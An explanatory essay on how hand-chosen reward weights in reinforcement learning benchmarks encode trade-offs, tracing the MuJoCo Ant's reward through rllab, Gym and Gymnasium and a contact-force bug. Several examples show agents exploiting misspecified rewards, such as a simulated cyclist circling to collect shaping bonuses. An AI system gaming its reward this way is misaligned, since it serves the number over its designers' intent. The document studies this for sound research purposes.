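# Hand-tuned reward coefficients in reinforcement learning benchmarks and the value judgments they contain

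## How a reward coefficient encodes a choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program (the agent) takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Researchers have applied the method to board games, data-centre cooling, robots and language models. They compare learning algorithms using benchmarks, which are shared software test tasks with the reward already written into the code.

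That reward is usually a sum of terms, each multiplied by a number that a person chose, called a reward coefficient or weight. A simulated walking robot, for example, might gain reward for speed and lose some for effort and for hard landings. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) notes that even experts commonly arrive at a reward function by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it does, changing something and training again. Some of the resulting coefficients express how much one result matters compared with another, while others only help the algorithm learn, and the code seldom marks which are which.

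### One robot, two routes

As an example, a small wheeled robot has to carry a parcel across a furnished room to a dock. Once a second it reads its sensors and moves. Its situation is the state, its movement is the action, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the robot reaches the dock or after 100 seconds. Rules for when an episode ends are called termination conditions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training is a search for the policy with the highest average return.

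Suppose the designer scores each second with a linear reward:

r = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + w3·f3

Here f1 is 1 on the step that reaches the dock and 0 otherwise, f2 is 1 on every step, and f3 counts bumps into furniture. The designer picks w1 = 20, w2 = −1 and w3 = −2. A short route takes 10 seconds with two bumps, so its return is 20 − 10 − 4 = 6. A longer route takes 16 seconds with no bumps and has a lower return, 20 − 16 = 4.

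The ratio of two weights sets how much of one outcome offsets a given amount of another. With these numbers, one bump lowers the return as much as two extra seconds. The short route saves six seconds but adds two bumps, so it has the higher return as long as a bump counts for less than three seconds. If the designer changes w3 from −2 to −5, the short route's return falls to 0 and the long route now has the higher return, although the robot and the room haven't changed.

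| Reward | Short route | Long route | Standing still for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 6 | 4 | −100 |
| Bump weight −5 | 0 | 4 | −100 |
| Original, all rewards × 10 | 60 | 40 | −1,000 |
| Original, plus 1 every second | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Original, plus 2 every second | 26 | 36 | 100 |

Multiplying every reward by ten, or by any other positive number, doesn't change the order of the behaviors. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change it, because the robot collects the constant six more times on the long route than on the short one, and a hundred times if it stands still. According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, adding a constant leaves the best policies unchanged if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that run forever or for a fixed time meet this condition, but tasks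 that end at a goal or at a failure typically do not.

A termination rule can change which behavior earns the most reward, just as a coefficient can. If the room has a staircase, a fall ends the episode, and the reward for arrival is cut from 20 to 5, the short route returns −9 and the long one −11. A robot that rolls down the stairs in the first second gets −1, the highest return of the three.

Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its face value. This can also change which route is better. In the version with the bump weight at −5, the long route led by 4 to 0. If the bumps fall on the eighth and ninth steps, a γ of 0.9 puts the short route ahead, at about −3.3 to the long route's −4.0. The horizon is often shorter than the value of γ suggests. For a driving program that acts ten times a second, Knox calculates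 that a γ of 0.99 cuts a reward to a tenth of its value after about 23 seconds. He also separates the discount that belongs to the task, which is part of the definition of good behaviour, from the one that an algorithm uses to keep learning stable, which is not.

### Outcomes, hints and arithmetic

The constants in a reward function look alike in code but can serve different purposes. One line might subtract 5 when a robot bumps into something, an outcome somebody wants to avoid. Another might add 0.1 whenever the robot faces its dock. Nobody cares which way the robot faces, but early in training it has probably never reached the dock, and this small reward, called a shaping reward, gives it something to learn from. A third line might divide all the rewards by 100 because large numbers make the learning algorithm unstable.

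The purposes a reward serves also interfere with one another. Knox gives the case of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the algorithm clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, purely for numerical reasons, a collision and an arrival have the same weight. Rewards that act as hints also conflict with rewards for outcomes. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a reward must both let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the behaviour its designers intended, and that these aims often conflict.

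Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the field's main textbook, give the standard advice that reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may capture many and lose the game. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports the same rule from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. It also reports Sutton and Barto's suggestion to put hints about how to reach the goal into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is. The rule has exceptions, since an agent with little time or memory sometimes gets closer to the designer's goal by training on a different one.

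Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them used shaping. They acknowledge that this is a judgment, because it is hard to tell whether a reward term is a hint or a desired outcome when nobody has written down the true objective.

### Shaping that cannot change the answer

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a bicycle example to show how a reward added to guide learning can go wrong. A cyclist moves along a row of positions towards a goal that gives a reward of 100, and each step subtracts 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses only 1, so each forward-and-back loop gains 1. With no discount and no time limit, the cyclist earns more by looping forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case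 from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The repair is to charge for the step back what the step forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential; it might be higher the nearer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

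F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Every policy that was optimal before the addition is optimal after it, and the other way round.

The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so all of them cancel except the first and last. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s0) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For the cyclist, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back now gives −4, so the loop loses 2, as it did without the hint.

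Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, that is safe for every task. Any other change may lead to a worse policy, and the designer can rule that out only by knowing more about the environment. A hand-made bonus for facing the dock might be harmless, but somebody would have to show that for the particular room.

The theorem fits well with Sutton and Barto's advice to put such hints in the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. Few designers seem to take this approach, at least in driving. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox examined in detail used a recognised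 safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe. He also warns that people who use the theorem often overlook its assumptions, including that the agent keeps a separate value for every state, which a neural network does not do.

### What counts as a value judgment

"Value judgment" here means only a trade-off that facts about the task do not settle. If only delivery time matters, each bump has a one per cent chance of jamming a wheel, and a jammed wheel takes 500 seconds to free, then a bump adds five seconds on average, and a designer can calculate the coefficient of −5. If the bumps instead startle a patient asleep in the room, the designer can measure how often the patient wakes, but no measurement can establish how many seconds of delay a night's sleep is worth, so the designer has to decide.

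Omitting an outcome from a reward function has the same effect as giving it a coefficient of zero, whether or not the designer intended it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of an environment "may implicitly express indifference" about the rest. Because the robot loses no reward for breaking vases, it may break any number of them to save a fraction of a second. The designer may never have thought about vases, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and penalise every possible disruption, so it would be unfair to read each omission as an opinion.

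### Can a single number express a goal?

All of this assumes that a designer's aims fit into one number per step. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the claim that they do: anything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true for this to hold. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Those preferences must meet five conditions:

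- Completeness: of any two prospects, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good. Having no view is not an option.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
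- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

The expected discounted sum of a reward that depends only on the latest step can match the designer's entire ranking if and only if all five conditions hold. The result applies to a designer who sets goals for a separate agent, provided that the reward can depend on what the designer observes.

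Continuity is the condition that forces an exchange rate between outcomes. Knox scores a successful trip at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50, which ranks the three as most people would. A trip with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, so it beats staying parked, and driving remains the better choice until the risk of a crash reaches one in six. A designer can agree with the ranking but find that risk appalling. A designer who believes that no saving of time could justify any added risk of a crash rejects continuity, and no finite weight can express that view.

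Hard limits cause a similar problem. Suppose the parcel robot must deliver as fast as possible while keeping the expected number of bumps to one or fewer. The short route (10 seconds, two bumps) breaks this limit, so the long route (16 seconds, no bumps) is better. Suppose also that on half of all days the room is clear and the trip takes 12 seconds with no bumps, whichever route the designer picks for the other days. Taking the short route on those other days now averages 11 seconds and one bump, compared with 14 seconds and no bumps for the long route. Both averages are within the limit, so the short route is now better. Adding days on which the choice makes no difference has reversed the preference, which violates independence. A fixed penalty per bump therefore cannot, in general, replace a limit on bumps. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same problem.

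Their theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that it is a weighted sum of the three or four terms the benchmark's designer thought of. The weights still have to come from the designer's preferences. Some researchers also resist the hypothesis itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas.

### The case for treating the weights as engineering

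A benchmark designer could fairly object that none of this applies to a toy, where there is no real parcel or sleeping patient and the number is there to make a simulated robot learn in a reasonable time. The objection has some support in theory. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour, and that the choice among them greatly affects how fast an agent learns. In the parcel room, any bump penalty above three seconds makes the long route better. A designer who wrote 400 would therefore get a robot that takes the same route as one whose designer wrote 4, so the larger number is not good evidence that its author cared a hundred times more about furniture.

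In a different room, where avoiding a bump takes a 50-second detour, the robot with a weight of 4 hits the furniture and the robot with a weight of 400 drives around it. So a weight whose exact value made no difference in one task can decide a trade-off when somebody copies it into another.

The most direct way to decide between the two readings is to change the weight and retrain the agent. If the agent only learns faster or slower, the weight was an aid; if it settles on different behaviour, the weight was setting a trade-off, whatever its author intended. The test needs more than one algorithm, because a reward can suit the algorithm it was tuned on and fail with others, a fault known as reward overfitting. Suppose one algorithm finds the short route and another finds the long one. Readers can compare the two for themselves if researchers report seconds, bumps and arrivals, but the return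 alone already includes the researchers' choice of bump weight, and changing that weight from −2 to −5 changes which algorithm scores higher. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward and reporting both returns.

One can also ask people what they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a person's preferences between sets of possible outcomes agree with those implied by a reward function, but acknowledges that the measure misleads if the stated preferences are not the person's real ones. A delivery robot has owners and bystanders to ask, but a simulated walker has no such stakeholders, so evidence about its reward weights has to come mainly from source code, version histories and what its designers wrote at the time.

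## The Ant robot: where its reward weights came from

The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot on which researchers have compared learning algorithms since 2015. It has a round torso and eight motorised joints, two on each leg, and its task is to move forward as fast as possible. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, which documents the version now in use, gives the robot's height as 75 centimetres and its weight as 911 grams. Because the Ant is only simulated, it has no owner or real electricity costs that could help explain its reward weights, so the only evidence about them is what its designers published.

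### Three versions of one reward

The earliest published version comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, were testing a way to make learning less noisy, and they needed difficult robots to test it on. Their quadruped earned, on every step,

r = v − 10⁻⁶·|u|² − 10⁻³·|f|² + 0.05

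Here v is forward speed in metres per second, u is the list of torques (turning forces) at the joints, and f is the list of impact forces on the body. The notation |u|² means the sum of the squared torques. The second term is the control cost, the third is the contact cost, and the constant at the end is the survival bonus, which the robot receives on each step until the episode ends.

A year later, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen et al., 2016) introduced rllab, a library of 31 control tasks that included the Ant. OpenAI published its own toolkit, Gym, the same year. Gym became the standard way to run such tasks, and the Farama Foundation now maintains its successor, Gymnasium. The Ant's reward has the same four terms in rllab, Gym and Gymnasium, but the weights are not all the same.

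| | Schulman and colleagues | Duan and colleagues (rllab) | Gymnasium, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control cost | 10⁻⁶ × squared torque | 0.005 × squared action | 0.5 × squared action |
| Contact cost | 10⁻³ × squared force | 5·10⁻⁴ × squared clipped force | 5·10⁻⁴ × squared clipped force |
| Survival bonus | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Height that ends the episode | below 0.2 m | below 0.2 m or above 1 m | below 0.2 m or above 1 m |
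| Longest episode | 2,000 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |

Between rllab and Gymnasium, the control weight rose a hundredfold and the survival bonus twentyfold, while the speed weight stayed at 1 and the contact weight did not change. The changes are therefore more than a uniform rescaling.

### Checking the units

The control costs use different units. Schulman and colleagues square the torques, while Gymnasium squares the action, a number between −1 and 1 for each joint, where 1 is the largest command the joint accepts. If a joint's greatest torque is T newton metres, a weight of 10⁻⁶ on squared torque is equivalent to a weight of 10⁻⁶·T² on squared action. With T at about 71, this is 0.005, rllab's figure. The increase from 10⁻⁶ to 0.005 may therefore be mostly a change of units.

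The increase from 0.005 to 0.5 is real if rllab's actions also run from −1 to 1. Duan and colleagues don't state the range, but their results are consistent with −1 to 1. Random actions gave their Ant an average return of 13.4, and the survival bonus can supply at most 25 points in 500 steps. If the actions had been torques, 10 newton metres at a single joint would have subtracted 0.5 from the reward at each step, ten times the bonus, and a positive return would be hard to explain. The comparisons below assume a range of −1 to 1.

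The contact cost changed more than its weight did. In the 2015 formula, an impact of 100 newtons subtracts 10 points, or 200 times the bonus of 0.05. Both later versions first clip each component of the force to between −1 and 1. The Ant has 13 body parts with six force components each, so the penalty can never exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 points a step, however hard the robot lands. Schulman and colleagues mention no limit of this kind. At its maximum, the clipped penalty cancels most of a 0.05 bonus but less than four per cent of Gymnasium's bonus of 1. A bug also set the penalty to zero in some versions.

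### What effort costs

If all eight joints work at half their limit, each squared action is 0.25 and the eight add up to 2. Gymnasium's weight of 0.5 makes this a penalty of 1 point per step, equal to the reward for 1 metre per second of speed or for one step of survival. Under rllab's weight, the penalty is 0.01.

The penalty grows with the square of the action, so each equal increase in effort adds more to the penalty than the last. In Gymnasium, raising all eight joints from 50 to 60 per cent of their limit adds 0.44 points to the penalty at each step, so it increases the reward only if the Ant moves more than 0.44 metres per second faster. In rllab, the threshold is 0.0044 metres per second.

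The next table applies both sets of weights to three invented behaviours over 1,000 steps, leaving out the contact cost.

| Behaviour | rllab weights | Gymnasium weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still without effort | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second, joints at half their limit | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| 2 metres per second, joints at their limit | 2,010 | −1,000 |

The faster Ant always scores higher with rllab's weights. With Gymnasium's, the slow walker scores the same as an Ant that goes nowhere, and the fast one scores far below both. A trained Ant would not hold every joint at its limit, and Farama Foundation reports that current algorithms can solve even the most complex of these tasks, so the weights don't stop the robot from learning to run. They do affect which ways of running score well. Gymnasium's return is therefore closer to speed minus a substantial penalty for effort than to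 a simple measure of how fast the Ant can go.

### The reason for the survival bonus

Schulman and colleagues explain only one of the four numbers in the quadruped's reward, the survival bonus. They write that this constant encourages longer episodes, because otherwise the squared penalties might lead to a policy that ends each episode as quickly as possible. The parcel robot had the same problem beside the staircase. The quadruped has it early in training, when it gets no reward for speed but is penalized for effort and impacts on every step.

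That explains why there should be a constant but not why it should be 0.05. To work, the bonus has to exceed the penalties a clumsy robot incurs per step. In the 2015 formula, with no impacts, it does so until the average joint torque reaches about 79 newton metres. Schulman and colleagues say only that the constant might be needed, and they don't report training without it or with a different value.

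If an untrained Ant in Gymnasium picks each action at random between −1 and 1, the average squared action is one third, and the control cost is 8/3 × 0.5, or about 1.33 points a step. The bonus is 1, so an Ant that moves at random without getting anywhere loses about a third of a point per step. Ending the episode early, which the bonus was meant to prevent, would improve its score. Keeping still would improve it more, earning nearly 1,000 points. With rllab's numbers, the control cost of random actions is about 0.013 a step, well below the bonus of 0.05.

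The bonus also penalizes falling, although none of the formulas has a term for falls, because a robot that falls loses all the bonuses it would have collected afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value Duan and colleagues used, an endless series of bonuses is worth 100 times one bonus. A robot that falls therefore loses up to 5 points with a bonus of 0.05 and up to 100 points with a bonus of 1, in addition to the reward it would have earned for speed. A designer who thinks of the bonus as a small encouragement to stay upright may not notice that raising it from 0.05 to 1 makes this penalty twenty times as large.

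The designers knew that these terms could trap an agent. Duan and colleagues write that penalties for falling and for excessive control create "apparent local optima", meaning behaviours that score better than any small variation on them but are not the best available. Their two examples are staying at the starting point and diving forward slowly. REINFORCE, an older algorithm they tested, tended to produce walkers that jumped forward and fell over, gaining a short burst of speed but never learning a stable gait.

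### The other robots

Gym and rllab share several other robots with the same kind of reward. The Hopper is a single leg. The Walker, a pair of legs, and the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, both move in two dimensions. The Humanoid has arms and legs and moves in three dimensions. The table lists each robot's penalty for holding every joint at half its limit and its survival bonus, both in points per step.

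| Robot | Half effort, rllab | Half effort, Gymnasium | Bonus, rllab | Bonus, Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hopper | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 1 | 1 |
| Walker | 0.0075 | 0.0015 | none | 1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.075 | 0.15 | none | none |
| Humanoid | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 5 |

The changes don't follow a pattern. Gymnasium's effort penalty is a hundred times rllab's for the Ant, twice rllab's for the Half-Cheetah, and a fifth of rllab's for the Hopper and Walker, so no single conversion of units could explain them all. Within Gymnasium, the Ant's penalty for half effort equals its reward for 1 metre per second of speed. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives a control weight of 0.001, which makes the Hopper's penalty for the same relative effort equal to its reward for less than a millimetre per second. It is much easier to believe that somebody adjusted each robot's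 weight separately until the robot learned, or never adjusted it at all, than that somebody thought effort mattered over a thousand times more for an Ant than for a Hopper.

The Half-Cheetah has no bonus in either library. It doesn't need one because its episodes don't end when it falls, so they all have the same length. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page lists only two reward terms, speed with a weight of 1 and control cost with a weight of 0.1.

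The Walker seems to have had a bonus at first, lost it, and later regained it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), an earlier paper by largely the same Berkeley group, gives the Hopper a bonus of 1 and describes the Walker only by what it adds to the Hopper. According to a caption to the learning curves, both robots can reach a score of −1 just by learning to balance, without any forward speed. In the paper with the quadruped, Schulman and colleagues plot cost, which is reward with its sign reversed. If these curves also show cost, the score is a reward of 1, which suggests that the Walker had the bonus too. The formula that Duan and colleagues print for the Walker a year later has no bonus, and apparently their code had none either, since random actions earned their Hopper 8.4 points and their Walker −1.7. Gym's Walker does have the bonus, so it earns 1,000 points for standing still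 for 1,000 steps, which would otherwise earn it nothing.

The bonus makes up a large share of the Hopper's score. Gymnasium counts the task as solved at a return of 3,800, and up to 1,000 of those points come from staying upright. A Hopper with that score averages about 2.8 metres per second, not the 3.8 a reader might infer.

Gym's documentation gives the Humanoid's action range as −0.4 to 0.4, so squared actions are small and so is the penalty for effort. The survival bonus is 5, compared with 0.2 in rllab and in the 2015 paper. Gymnasium also multiplies the Humanoid's speed by 1.25, while every other robot in the table has a speed weight of 1. With these weights, surviving one step earns as much reward as moving at 4 metres per second during that step, which is a fast run for a person.

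The 1.25 looks like a by-product of the code. The simulator takes five small steps for each action. If a programmer multiplied the distance moved over all five steps by 0.25, then divided by the duration of only one step, the result would be exactly 1.25 times the speed. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, not documented. If it is right, nobody decided that a Humanoid's speed should count for 25 per cent more than an Ant's.

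### Errors in the printed specification

Published formulas can also contain errors. Duan and colleagues write that the Hopper's episode ends when its forward pitch is less than 0.2 radians in either direction. A hopper starts upright, with a pitch near zero, so this rule would end the episode immediately. Gymnasium does the opposite and counts the robot as healthy as long as its angle stays within 0.2 radians. rllab's code must have worked the same way for the Hopper to learn anything.

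Other slips are harder to resolve. The Ant's contact cost uses the squared force, but the Humanoid's formula uses the force without a square, which might be deliberate or a missing exponent. For a pole-balancing task, the text states that no termination condition applies, then gives one in the next sentences. These discrepancies affect anyone who rebuilds a task from the paper, but not people who run the software. The authors refer readers to the code for the physical details, and the slips suggest that they regarded it as the real specification.

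### What the record shows about the origin

The earliest published source for the Ant is from 2015. Duan and colleagues trace most of their robots to older work: the Hopper to research on one-legged machines from 1984 and a 2011 paper by Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov, the Half-Cheetah to Paweł Wawrzyński in 2007, and the Humanoid to Tassa, Erez and Todorov in 2012. For the Ant they cite only the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. In a footnote, *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which describes a rival set of tasks, calls it "Philipp Moritz's 'ant' quadruped", after the second author of that paper. Farama Foundation dates the models in the collection to around 2012, which may be true of the others. These credits are for bodies and tasks, so they are not evidence of when the reward weights were set.

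The link to Gym is less well documented. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) write in *OpenAI Gym* that a few of the robot tasks "are adapted from RLLab", but they give no reward formula or weights, and no reasons for changing any weights. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) likewise describes many of Gym's robot tasks as adaptations of rllab's. Gymnasium's Ant is consistent with this, since it has rllab's contact weight, clipping and upper height limit, none of which are in the 2015 formula.

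Gymnasium's documentation credits the Ant environment to Schulman and colleagues, but the environment doesn't use their reward. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* also describes its Ant as the one presented in the 2015 paper and implemented in Gymnasium. It sets the control weight to 0.5, the contact weight to 5·10⁻⁴ and the bonus to 1. The 0.5 doesn't appear in the 2015 paper, so the citation doesn't explain why that weight was chosen.

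John Schulman co-wrote both Berkeley papers, the rllab paper and the Gym paper, so the weights may have spread through shared code and conversation. None of the four publications records a decision to change the Ant's weights. Someone may have dropped a factor by mistake, since 0.005 is 0.5 × 0.01 and removing the 0.01 leaves Gym's weight. Or someone may have raised the control cost weight on purpose to get a calmer gait. In either case, the larger bonus could have been a correction, because a bonus of 0.05 would be far too small to offset a control cost that averages 1.33 for random actions. The dropped factor seems more likely, because Gym's weight is exactly 100 times rllab's and the neighbouring contact weight didn't change, but this is guesswork.

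The sources give few reasons for their reward terms. Besides the explanation of the constant, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* gives one for the Walker's impact penalty, which is there "to encourage a smooth walk rather than a hopping gait". This is a preference about the result, since a hopping gait might be just as fast but the designers didn't want it. Duan and colleagues add a small penalty for the Humanoid's sideways and vertical speed, to discourage deviation from the forward direction. These reasons explain why a term is included, but none of the sources justifies the size of any weight or reports how many values its authors tried.

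The Berkeley group probably did not consider this a gap. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* presents its rewards as simple and "minimally informative", in contrast to earlier work on walking robots that built notions of balance and stepping into the controller. That is a fair point for a paper about an algorithm, because the algorithm deserves more credit when the reward contains less information about how to walk. But a reward with very little of that information can still set how much speed a unit of effort is worth.

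### What later researchers kept and dropped

Researchers with other aims were willing to change these rewards. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) trains agents partly on a learned simulation of the robot. For Hopper, it removes the survival bonus and replaces most of the early-ending rule with a penalty of 10 points for each metre that the robot's height falls below 0.45 metres. For Ant, it keeps both the bonus and the early ending.

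*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The researchers removed Gym's torque penalties, reasoning that people can't see torques in a video, so a reward that includes them doesn't represent what people prefer. They also replaced the early endings with a penalty, because an episode that stops when the robot falls gives away information about the task. On the Ant, they asked the judges to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The human feedback did significantly better than feedback generated from the programmed reward, and the researchers judged the hand-written bonus for staying upright to be less useful than the people's judgments.

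The argument about torques is sound for a viewer but weaker for an owner, who would care about effort even without seeing it because they would have to pay for power and replacement motors.

The main reason to leave the weights unchanged is to keep results comparable with earlier ones. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) calls the standard Gym rewards "extremely simplistic" and says that its planning method, which looks only a few steps ahead, would have scored better with a reward designed for it. It used the standard rewards anyway so that readers could compare its results with other people's.

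In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, advises users who load their own robot to set the control weight "according to the needs of the robot", starting at 0 and raising it as required. Its examples use 0.001 for the ANYmal B and 0.05 for the Unitree Go1, both real four-legged robots. These weights are far below the default of 0.5, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because each robot has its own range of actions.

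In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical Ant. They made it a third of the simulated robot's size because a body 75 centimetres tall that weighs only 0.9 kilograms would be hard to make from ordinary materials. They dropped the survival bonus, the control cost and the contact cost, and rewarded only progress. The survival bonus was no longer needed because the task has no episodes. The robot walks back and forth inside a circle and can keep going even after it rolls onto its back. With this reward, it learned to walk in about an hour with either of two very different algorithms.

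During development, effort and impacts wore down this robot's feet, cracked its leg housings and wore out the gears of its cheaper motors. Lupu and colleagues fitted oversized motors, reinforced the legs and gave the feet rubbery socks, but didn't change the reward. Their robot takes joint positions as commands, so a penalty on squared actions would have discouraged certain postures more than it discouraged effort.

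## MuJoCo tasks: rewards that changed between versions, and what that did to comparisons

Gym and Gymnasium include a version number in each task's name, such as the v3 in Ant-v3. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention that a developer who changes how a task behaves should also raise its version number. By 2019, however, the name Ant-v3 no longer guaranteed that two papers had used the same task with the same reward, because the task also depended on the MuJoCo simulator, which has its own version numbers.

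### How the contact cost disappeared

On 20 June 2019, the GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers in the Ant's observation were always zero. Those 84 numbers are the contact forces on the robot's body parts, and they were zero even though it was standing on the ground.

Another user, AlexanderGri, found the cause in MuJoCo's changelog. Older versions of the simulator calculated these forces at every step. From version 2.0, it calculated them only if the robot's model contained a force sensor or the program requested them. Gym's code did not request them, so it read a list of zeros. The reward formula still subtracted the contact cost, as documented, but that cost was always zero. The Humanoid lost its penalty in the same way. A third user called this a severe bug that could mislead researchers and invalidate comparisons with published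 papers.

Christopher Hesse, who worked on Gym, proposed returning to the older simulator. AlexanderGri objected that users would lose new features, such as the simulation of soft objects, and suggested adding sensors to the models or requesting the forces directly. Hesse chose the older simulator, so the tasks did not change and anyone who installed MuJoCo 2.0 still got zeros.

The problem came up again in February 2022. *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported a run of ten million random steps in which every contact force was zero. The user had MuJoCo 2.1, the version in the installation instructions, and believed the older one required a paid licence, but another user pointed out that licences for older versions were now free. With MuJoCo 1.5, the contact forces over a million steps ranged from −1 to 1, the limits at which Gym clips them.

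The lost penalty was small for the Ant. Gym clips the forces, so the penalty came to at most 39 points over a 1,000-step episode, while the survival bonus alone totals 1,000. Losing the observations probably mattered more, since the agent could no longer sense which feet were touching the ground.

The Humanoid's penalty could be larger. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, its weight is 5·10⁻⁷, but the code does not clip each force to 1, so a force of 1,000 newtons would subtract 0.5 points. The page is inconsistent about the upper limit. Its formula applies a limit of 10 to the squared force, which would keep the penalty below a hundred-thousandth of a point. Its list of settings applies the same limit to the finished penalty, which could reach 10 points a step, twice the survival bonus. The second reading is more plausible because the penalty would have no practical effect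 under the first.

### A comparison with two different rewards

Version 4 came out in 2022, after Google DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and released its own Python interface for it. Gym's developers moved the tasks to that interface and fixed the contact forces, but for the Ant they made the forces optional and turned them off by default. With the option off, the agent doesn't observe the forces and the reward doesn't penalize them.

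According to the release notes for Gym 0.24.0, the reason was that switching the contact forces on led to "significantly worse performance". The notes also state that version 3 did not apply the contact setting. That was true of version 3 with a recent simulator, but the penalty had worked with MuJoCo 1.5.

Andreas Kallinteris, who later co-wrote the Gymnasium paper, noticed that the experiment had used different reward functions for the two groups of agents it compared. It deducted the contact cost only from the rewards of agents that observed contact forces, so the two groups' returns measured different things. Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces the exchange that followed. Rodrigo de Lazcano, who had added the version 4 tasks, agreed on 15 December 2022. He wrote that the original justification, that observing the forces made performance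 worse, "is wrong, sorry about that", and promised new experiments.

The unequal rewards make the experiment hard to interpret, but they may not explain its result. The contact cost can account for a difference of at most 39 points between two Ants that behave identically. If the gap was much larger than that, either the extra observations slowed learning or the penalty changed what the agents learned to do. Separating these explanations would require training some agents with only the contact-force observations and others with only the penalty.

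The table lists the forms the Ant has taken since version 2, including version 5, which followed in 2024:

| Task and simulator | Contact cost in the reward | Contact forces in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-v2 or v3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ant-v2 or v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | Always zero | 84 zeros |
| Ant-v4, default | No | No |
| Ant-v4, contact forces on | Yes | Yes |
| Ant-v5 (2024) | Yes | Yes |

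### The repairs in version 5

De Lazcano saw no need for a version 5, and a second maintainer hoped a note in the documentation would be enough. The Farama Foundation still released version 5 on 8 October 2024, according to its *Gymnasium Release Notes*. The new version restored the Ant's contact cost by default and fixed a separate bug that had kept the Humanoid's at zero throughout version 4.

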